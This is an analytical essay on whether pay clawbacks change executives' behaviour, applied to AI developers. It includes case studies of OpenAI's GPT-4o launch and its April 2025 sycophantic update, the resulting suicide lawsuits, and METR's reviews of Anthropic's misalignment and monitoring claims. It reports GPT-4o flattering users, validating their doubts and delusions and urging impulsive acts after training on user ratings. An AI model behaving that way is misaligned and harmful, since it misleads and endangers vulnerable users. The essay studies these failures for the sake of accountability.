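Most evidence on whether clawbacks change executives' behaviour comes from American companies that adopted them voluntarily, years before Rule 10D-1. By 2013, about 60% of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American share index, had a clawback policy, according to *Clawback provisions* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016). *Determinants and consequences of clawback provisions in management compensation contracts* (Velte, 2020) reviews 44 empirical studies. The best-known ones are about accounting, because a typical policy lets the board recover pay that was based on misstated accounts.

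### Fewer corrected accounts

In *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (2013), Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin matched companies that adopted a clawback with similar companies that had none, and compared how the two groups changed. After adoption, misstatements became rarer and share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

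Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012) found the same result in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*. They followed 2,183 non-financial companies from 2000 to 2009, of which 343 adopted a clawback. These 343 companies later had to correct 11.9% of their annual accounts from before adoption and 1.3% of those from after it.

Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway. In a comparison of 254 matched pairs of companies, those without clawbacks also restated their accounts less often over time, and adopting a clawback was associated with a further drop of about six percentage points. Errors took about 15 months on average to emerge, so the latest accounts had also had less time for them to appear, but the result held when the final year was excluded.

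A harder problem is that Chan and colleagues measured restatements, which also trigger the clawback. An executive who would lose a bonus over a restatement has a reason to resist making one. Auditors may also have checked less thoroughly. After adoption, audit fees fell by about 6.5% and auditors finished one to two days sooner. Chan and colleagues took this as a sign that auditors saw less risk, but auditors who do less work can also find fewer errors. An AI developer's clawback would have the same weakness if it depended on safety incidents that the developer itself reported.

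Boards also seldom used their new power. Strategic Finance's *Clawback provisions for executive compensation* describes a 2017 working paper on 242 companies that adopted a clawback and later restated their accounts. Only three disclosed that they had enforced it. Many voluntary policies required misconduct as well as an error, so some of the other 239 may have had no grounds to act. Still, an executive who knew how rarely companies reported enforcing clawbacks had little reason to fear for her bonus. Either the threat to her reputation mattered more than the money, or something other than the clawback improved the accounts.

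### Which companies adopt clawbacks

Selection makes it hard to isolate a clawback's effect, because companies that choose to adopt one may already differ from those that do not, or may be changing in other ways at the same time. After an embarrassing accounting error, for example, a company might hire a new finance chief, buy better software and adopt a clawback in the same year. Its accounts could then improve even if the clawback contributed nothing.

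Firms that adopted clawbacks were larger and slower-growing than those that did not, had more independent boards and were more likely to have restated their accounts before. Researchers can match the two groups on traits they can observe, but not on traits they can't, such as how seriously a new chief executive takes the accounts.

Another possibility is that companies with reliable accounts adopt clawbacks to show that their accounts are reliable, since they have little to lose. Chan and colleagues argued against this in 2012 because adopters had, if anything, restated slightly more often than other companies beforehand. That is a good argument against the signalling explanation, but it also fits the idea that companies adopt clawbacks after embarrassing restatements. The researchers also found that adopters' boards, auditors and shareholders changed no more than those of matched companies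 around the time of adoption. This counts against a general clean-up, though the comparison would not detect a change of finance chief.

Rule 10D-1 removes companies' choice over whether to adopt a clawback, but it also leaves no listed companies without one for comparison. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) reported only a handful of recoveries so far. In April 2025, for example, the retailer Macy's recovered $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. Restatements often take years to surface, so it is too early to know whether the rule has reduced misreporting. Boards that adopted a policy only because they had to may also be less willing to enforce it than boards that adopted one voluntarily.

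### Moving to what the clawback does not cover

A manager who wants to report a higher profit this year has two main options. She can make optimistic estimates, for instance of how many customers will never pay their bills, but if they are too optimistic, the company may have to restate its accounts. She can also cut research or advertising, and because the accounts are still accurate, no clawback applies.

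Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether managers switch from raising profits through accounting estimates to raising them through spending and sales decisions. They compared 236 companies that adopted clawbacks with 236 matched companies between 2000 and 2009. In years when adopters' estimates raised profits, the increase shrank by about 2% of assets relative to the matched companies. But spending on research, advertising and overheads fell by 2.4% of assets. Cash flow from operations also fell, which suggests that managers were offering discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward.

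Total manipulation did not fall and may have risen slightly. About 58% of adopters switched methods of manipulation, compared with 30% of the matched companies. The switch was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose investors traded in and out quickly. Companies that switched had higher profits and share prices at first, but the gains had disappeared after three years.

The main weakness is that the researchers inferred manipulation from spending that was unusually low for the industry. Spending would look equally low whether a manager cancelled a hopeless project or cancelled a promising one to reach a profit target. Selection bias is less of a concern, because they calculated that a hidden difference between the groups would have to be very large to overturn the result.

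Biddle, Chan and Joo (2020) found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers with a lot of performance-based pay moved money from research to capital spending, such as equipment, and invested less efficiently overall. Accounting rules may partly explain this shift, because companies generally deduct research costs from profit at once but spread the cost of equipment over several years. Aanen found in a master's thesis that companies with clawbacks also published more profit figures that they had defined themselves, outside standard accounting rules, and that the quality of these figures fell.

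Safety research at an AI developer also costs money now and may bring in no revenue this year. A fast-growing developer whose clawback covers only its accounts could therefore have slightly more reason to cut that research.

### Corporate risk-taking

In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) used several statistical methods, including matching, to test whether clawbacks make executives more cautious. After companies adopted clawbacks, their share prices became less volatile and their investment and financial policies became more conservative. The gains were larger at companies that spent little on research or had a record of wrongdoing, so they might be smaller at an AI developer, which spends heavily on research. The finding most relevant to safety comes from their 2019 draft, which reported that companies with clawbacks dealt with legal, environmental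 and cyberattack risks earlier.

*Do Voluntary Clawback Adoptions Curb Overinvestment?* covers 1,093 companies that adopted clawbacks between 2006 and 2012. Overinvestment fell, most of all under executives who had more option pay or whom the researchers classed as overconfident. The result for overconfident executives is surprising, because they should not expect to trigger a penalty. One explanation is that better accounts made it easier for shareholders to see bad investments and object to them.

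In a University of Manitoba thesis, *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior*, Zhang found lower risk at banks and brokers after they adopted clawbacks. The sample covers 228 financial firms from 2007, just before the worst of the financial crisis, to 2012. Markets calmed down after the crisis regardless of clawbacks, so the result depends on how well the comparison removes that effect.

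These studies all rely heavily on ordinary ups and downs in profits and share prices. A firm that sells insurance against a rare crash earns steady profits until the crash comes. Similarly, an AI developer's share price could stay stable while the chance of a catastrophe grew.

### How a board can offset the rule

When a clawback puts an executive's bonus at risk, the board can change the rest of her pay. Aanen found that total pay rose after companies adopted clawbacks, mainly because executives received more pay that did not depend on performance. A study of finance chiefs at large American companies from 2007 to 2013, summarised by the American Accounting Association, found that adoption was associated with a 98% increase in how strongly their pay depended on accounting results. Boards may have made this change because they trusted the accounts more, but it also raised the reward for hitting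 an accounting target.

British and EU rules on bankers' pay are harder to study because they took effect at most large banks at about the same time, leaving few similar banks for comparison. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) cites evidence from Colonnello and colleagues (2018) that banks responded to pay regulation by replacing bonuses with fixed pay. The paper's own contribution is a mathematical model of why a board would do this and when a rule would still work.

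In the model, a bank manager chooses how carefully to manage risk. Care takes effort, and nobody can observe it. More care makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date, so the only evidence of her choice is how long the bank survives. Shareholders, who set her pay, want less care than society does, because lenders expect a government bailout and so lend at low interest rates even when the bank takes big risks.

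The shareholders' cheapest contract is a bonus that she receives only if the bank is still operating at some date T. She chooses the level of care a if

V × I(T) = c′(a)

V is what the bonus is worth to her today, and c′(a) is the burden on her of taking slightly more care. I(T) is the proportional increase in the bank's chance of surviving until T when she takes a little more care. It is zero on the first day and grows with time. The board can therefore motivate her with a larger bonus or a longer wait. If the wait is longer, the shareholders have to promise her more, because she is more impatient than they are.

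Suppose an executive's bonus is worth $1 million to her and falls due after three years, and a regulator then requires six. If the bank's failure rate is constant, surviving six years is twice as informative as surviving three, so a bonus worth $500,000 to her gives her the same incentive. The board adds $500,000 in salary to stop her leaving for another employer. She takes as much care as before, but a clawback that covers only bonuses can no longer reach half her pay. If she discounts the future by four percentage points a year more than the shareholders do, the change costs the shareholders only about $8,000.

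If the regulator makes the manager wait only slightly longer for her bonus, the board does better to leave all her pay in it. The longer wait then makes her more careful, and a little extra care costs the shareholders almost nothing. Moderate deferral therefore reliably increases care when the manager has good offers elsewhere. When she doesn't, the effect depends on how quickly survival shows how careful she was, and even a small delay can make her less careful.

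In the model, very long deferral always leads to less care. More care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to defer, so shareholders eventually settle for less. The PRA's decision to cut deferral for higher-paid senior managers from seven years to four therefore did not necessarily make those managers more reckless.

A compulsory clawback of the bonus adds nothing, because the bonus already depends on the bank's survival. Clawback helps only if it covers salary too, which would stop the board from making the switch in the example. British regulators have considered covering salary. But the right clawback period would still depend on how quickly bad decisions come to light, which a regulator may not know.

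Hoffmann and colleagues would therefore start by having regulators make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank. Shareholders would then lose more if it failed, which would give them a reason to reward executives for being careful. The argument applies whenever shareholders escape part of the harm, with or without a bailout. An AI developer's shareholders might escape it after a disaster that mainly hurt outsiders. For them, the closest equivalent to the bank rule is probably liability that the company can pay.

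Because companies compete for AI talent, many managers are in the case where moderate deferral works. The model's implications are less clear for founders, who may control the company that sets their pay and whose wealth is mostly in shares they already own. The model also gives the manager only one job. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, an earlier paper by the same economists, models an employee who must win business as well as prevent later losses. This is closer to the position of an executive who must both release products and keep them safe.

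### From accounting errors to safety failures

Accounting errors suit clawbacks unusually well. They are fairly common. Before adopting clawbacks, the companies in the 2012 study had to correct about one in eight of their annual accounts. The errors usually come to light within a year or two, accounting rules define what counts as an error, and a company can calculate how much of a bonus depended on it. A severe AI failure, by contrast, might be rare, slow to appear and hard to trace to one decision.

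The rarity of disasters alone greatly weakens the incentive that clawback creates. Suppose two executives each have a $10 million bonus that they lose if their releases lead to a disaster within four years. The careful executive's releases carry a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, and the careless one's carry 2%. The careful executive keeps her bonus 98% of the time and the careless one 92%. Quadrupling the risk therefore costs the careless executive only about $580,000 on average, before any discount for delay. Extending the period to ten years raises the cost to about $1.3 million, still a small part of her bonus.

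No study appears to have tested whether clawbacks triggered by safety failures prevent those failures. Such a study would be difficult because even hundreds of companies might have too few disasters to compare. The accounting results are therefore weak evidence that the threat of losing pay after a catastrophe would make AI executives more careful.

These studies are better evidence about a clawback triggered by breaches of a safety framework, such as releasing a model without a required test. Like an accounting error, a missing test has a date and leaves a record. Executives would probably skip fewer required tests if their pay depended on running them.

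But executives might cut safety work that the framework does not require, as managers in the 2015 study cut research when the clawback covered only the accounts. AI developers also write their own frameworks, so executives could press for a shorter list of tests. To detect this, a reviewer would have to compare the staff, computing power and time the company devoted to all safety work, not only the required tests, before and after it adopted the policy.

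## OpenAI's GPT-4o: what a reviewer of two release decisions would find

Two of OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o are unusually well documented. The company launched the model, which works with text, images and audio, in ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update to the model, then withdrew it within days because it had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI has admitted that releasing the update was wrong. It has not said the same about the launch, and most of the detailed claims about the launch come from people who are suing the company.

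### The launch in May 2024

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* contains the fullest case against the launch. The law firm filed it in October 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint's claims are allegations unless other evidence supports them.

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. They say this left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it could cause harm.

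In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. An employee said colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A member of the testing team conceded that doing the tests so quickly was not ideal. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

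Testing probably lasted more than a week. In its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's risks published that August, OpenAI said outside testers had worked with early versions since March. The rushed part seems to have been the evaluation of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Extending those tests would probably not have revealed a danger to a suicidal teenager.

It is also unclear who objected, because the Raines do not name the staff whom Altman supposedly overruled. Tech Justice Law, which represents several plaintiffs, said in a press release that the family expected to show that the safety team opposed the release and that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, quit over it. Sutskever did resign the day after the launch, but he said in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI under Altman. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with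 him, left a few days later and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's priorities and his team's shortage of computing power, not this launch in particular.

The plaintiffs have stronger evidence about how OpenAI tested the model. They point to figures that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5. On a test of requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked one question at a time but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launch almost entirely with single questions. If so, several more months of the same tests would have kept producing perfect scores. TSB made a similar mistake when it tested only one of the two data centres it launched with.

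### New instructions on self-harm

OpenAI also changed how it wanted ChatGPT to respond to users in distress. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. ChatGPT was now supposed to let users in distress feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation".

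TIME reported that the new guidance also banned ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the two rules contradictory. In February 2025 OpenAI revised the document again and moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations that called for extra care.

The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce is narrower. It may not have covered a teenager who confided that he was thinking about killing himself. OpenAI could also argue that a flat refusal would abandon someone who needed help. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed instead that ChatGPT should immediately tell a suicidal user that it is not human and direct them to a crisis line or someone they trust. A reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI had consulted clinicians before it changed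 the rule, and what they had advised.

### The flattering update of April 2025

The source for the second decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory and its access to recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees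 with them.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the release process.

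Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, noticed that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none explicitly reported. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

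The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI measured users' reactions partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. A model trained this way will probably get high ratings in a test too, whether or not its answers are good for people. A reviewer who raised this objection would not be relying on hindsight, because it could have been made before the launch.

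In OpenAI's defence, the testers' warnings were vague and the company could reverse the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. TSB could not go back once it had moved its customers' data. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so even a few days with a bad update could affect a lot of them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

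OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. Its published account is candid for a company writing about itself, but it attributes every decision to "we" and never identifies who weighed the testers' doubts against the numbers.

### Who decides on a release

When GPT-4o launched, OpenAI's safety framework was the Preparedness Framework (Beta), adopted five months earlier (OpenAI, 2023). It covered catastrophic risks, set up a Safety Advisory Group and barred the release of models above a certain level of risk. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. The board created its Safety and Security Committee two weeks after the launch. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, when it became independent of management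 and gained the power to delay releases.

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, nine days before the flattering update. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can accept or reject the advice, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. But OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks only in models that might be at the frontier, so an update to an existing model's personality may never have reached the advisory group, let alone the board.

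In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework likewise deals with catastrophic and "systemic" risks.

OpenAI tightened its procedure again that autumn, after a research model gained limited access to the internet and the company paused its most advanced training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing that the new controls require during development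 at 20%.

A safety case would help a later reviewer more than test scores would, because it records why the company thought the scores were good enough. In April 2025, for example, someone would have had to explain why the testers' unease did not matter. But this helps only if OpenAI requires a safety case for ordinary updates and expects it to cover emotional harm to individual users, and it is unclear whether OpenAI does either.

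### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI designed it negligently and failed to warn users, and that the company is responsible for their son's death. In November, two legal groups filed seven more suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

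OpenAI and Altman supported a proposal to handle the California cases together, while the Raines opposed it. In February 2026, a judge approved it for 12 cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Fifteen months after the Raines sued, it was still an open question whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT.

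A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about overlap with a state suit over the same deaths and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

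Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. Courts have usually treated software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will have to rely mainly on negligence. The court would then look more closely at what OpenAI knew before the launch and which tests a careful company would have run, much as the PRA did with TSB's chief information officer.

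The company also disputes that it caused Adam's death. In its answer to the Raines, filed in November 2025, it blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines reply that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversation or alerted his parents. Both figures could be accurate. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

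### The claims against Sam Altman

An American executive is generally not liable for a company's wrongdoing just because he runs it. Plaintiffs have to show that he took part in the wrongdoing or directed it, so the Raines allege that Altman "personally participated" in bringing GPT-4o to market and knew that the testing was insufficient.

The claim that he overruled his safety team also appears in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The three complaints use much the same wording and quote the same anonymous employee, so they should not count as three independent sources. The Florida Attorney General made a broader allegation, that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. Texas has sued him too, under its consumer protection laws, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over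 ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported.

Lines's lawyers also quote Sutskever, who accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever compiled that criticism before the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, six months before the launch. His accusation might lead a jury to distrust Altman's testimony, but it is not evidence of what Altman decided in May 2024.

Even if he did rush the launch, the plaintiffs must connect it to deaths that came much later. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, as well as the revised Model Spec. The version that Adam used in his last months was therefore not quite the one that Altman allegedly hurried out. Other people may have approved the changes that mattered most. (The flattering update itself cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before it came out.)

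The Raines are also suing ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors who they believe influenced the launch, and they plan to add the names when they learn them. At TSB, the regulator could look up the responsible manager in a document filed before that company's launch.

Taking back Altman's pay would have little effect. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and the company reported paying him about $76,000 that year. He has a large fortune from other investments, so damages awarded against him personally could cost him far more, unless OpenAI or an insurer paid them. A clawback would have more effect on colleagues who held a stake in the company. According to the Raines, OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in less than a year after the launch.

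### Putting the six questions to GPT-4o

One of OpenAI's two relevant written standards, its safety framework, did not cover the harm that the families allege. The 2023 version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The nearest category it tracked was persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion, which was low enough for release, and dropped the category in 2025. Both decisions may therefore have complied with the framework, and if OpenAI had adopted a clawback for breaches of it, the company might have recovered no money for either decision.

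The Model Spec covered both harms, since it banned encouraging self-harm and discouraged sycophancy. But it described how models should behave, not which tests they had to pass before release. OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour gives reviewers a firmer standard for later updates, if the company wrote that promise into its procedures.

OpenAI reviewed the April update itself within days because users could see the problem. The May launch went to court only after a death. A judge and jury will review it, and the court can demand documents that outside researchers have no power to obtain. If every major launch were automatically reviewed after six months, GPT-4o would have been reviewed in November 2024, while Adam was still alive, and the reviewers might have asked how the model behaved in long conversations.

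Nobody at OpenAI is known to have lost pay over either decision. If a jury ordered Altman to pay damages now, two and a half years after the launch, the delay would reduce the deterrent value of the damages by only about 12% at the 5% discount rate used earlier. He might reasonably have given more weight to the chance that he would never have to pay than to the delay.

On the public evidence, a reviewer could fault the April decision more confidently than the May one. OpenAI has admitted the facts about April, and the weakness of the A/B test was visible beforehand. The reviewer would first need internal records to establish what happened in the May launch.

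| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Test plans for GPT-4o before and after the launch date moved | Which tests OpenAI shortened or dropped |
| Safety staff's requests for more time, and the replies | Whether Altman overruled anyone, and about what |
| The Safety Advisory Group's advice and the final approval | Who approved the launch and what they knew |
| Drafts of the Model Spec from 2024 and 2025 | Why the self-harm rules changed and who objected |
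| Approvals of later updates | Who was responsible for the version each victim used |
| Expert testers' notes from April 2025 | How clearly they warned about the update |
| Minutes or messages from the April launch decision | Who chose the user ratings over the testers' doubts |

Some of these records may not exist. A group could have settled the April question in a short meeting that nobody recorded, and OpenAI had no known rule that made a named person responsible for the missing record. In that case the reviewer could still conclude that the company had made a mistake, but would struggle to justify taking money from any one person for it.

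## METR's reviews of Anthropic: independent examination without penalties

Outsiders will probably see the OpenAI records needed to review GPT-4o only if a court orders it. Anthropic has let reviewers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) read some of its internal documents without a court order. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and informs the public about their risks.

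METR's staff are the nearest existing counterpart to the Venetian inquisitors who went through a dead doge's papers. Unlike the inquisitors, they examine a company that is still making decisions, see only what it agrees to show them, and cannot penalize anyone. METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

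### What Anthropic claims in its risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's case on misalignment has several layers, so if one fails, another may hold. It argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It also thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would have some chance of stopping it.

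In August Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' chats, which The Next Web considered more serious. METR has published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research, but not of the section on weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with disclosing more than it had to.

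### Who decides, and the promise to pause

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on releases, and METR has no vote. METR recorded its views on one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 23 September 2026 and published them almost seven weeks later. It considered the model substantially better than an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, but probably unable to fully automate AI research. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit this summary of its views before METR approved the final text.

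In February 2026 Anthropic removed a stronger constraint from its policy, a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors did. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin later cited this change among his reasons for doubting the company. He also objected that it had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models used only inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

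The argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone does not stop its rivals. But the old commitment gave a reviewer something definite to check. If Anthropic had carried on without the assurance it required of itself, it would have broken a written promise, like a doge who opened a state letter without councillors present. Without that commitment, a reviewer has to ask whether the company's judgement was sound, which is harder to settle and a weaker basis for taking away anyone's pay.

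### Right answers, weak evidence

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training.

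METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability may not hold for the next model. The August report covered the period up to 15 July. By the time the review came out on 20 October, METR had tested Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially more capable on some tasks.

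METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in its May review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

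Neither problem led to a catastrophe, so a clawback triggered by disasters would not have applied to either, and a reviewer who looked only at results would have found no fault with Anthropic.

### The missing 0.03

METR's next inquiry went much deeper. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

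METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

This made the August report look too reassuring. In the published text, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of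 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible as a report of the central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. Nobody could have found this gap between the two versions by reading only the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

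### Who controlled the evidence

The terms of METR's access differed from one piece of work to the next.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October: misalignment review | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
| 5 November: pace of AI research | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information |
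| 9 November: Mythos 5.2 summary | Use of the model and some company information | Review and edit it, subject to METR's approval |

Anthropic used its right to redact in the second case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because publishing a faster way to train models could make the AI race more dangerous. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

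Because of the redactions, readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. On the main public measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest figure would mean that progress had hardly accelerated. Readers cannot check the evidence METR found most persuasive in settling on a figure of about two.

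Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information, although Brinsa reported that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. The investigators at Wells Fargo had freer access, but the bank's directors commissioned them after a scandal, when the bank had little choice.

The terms became more generous in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six evaluators began working at Anthropic, which could not veto what they published. METR still faced redactions on 5 November.

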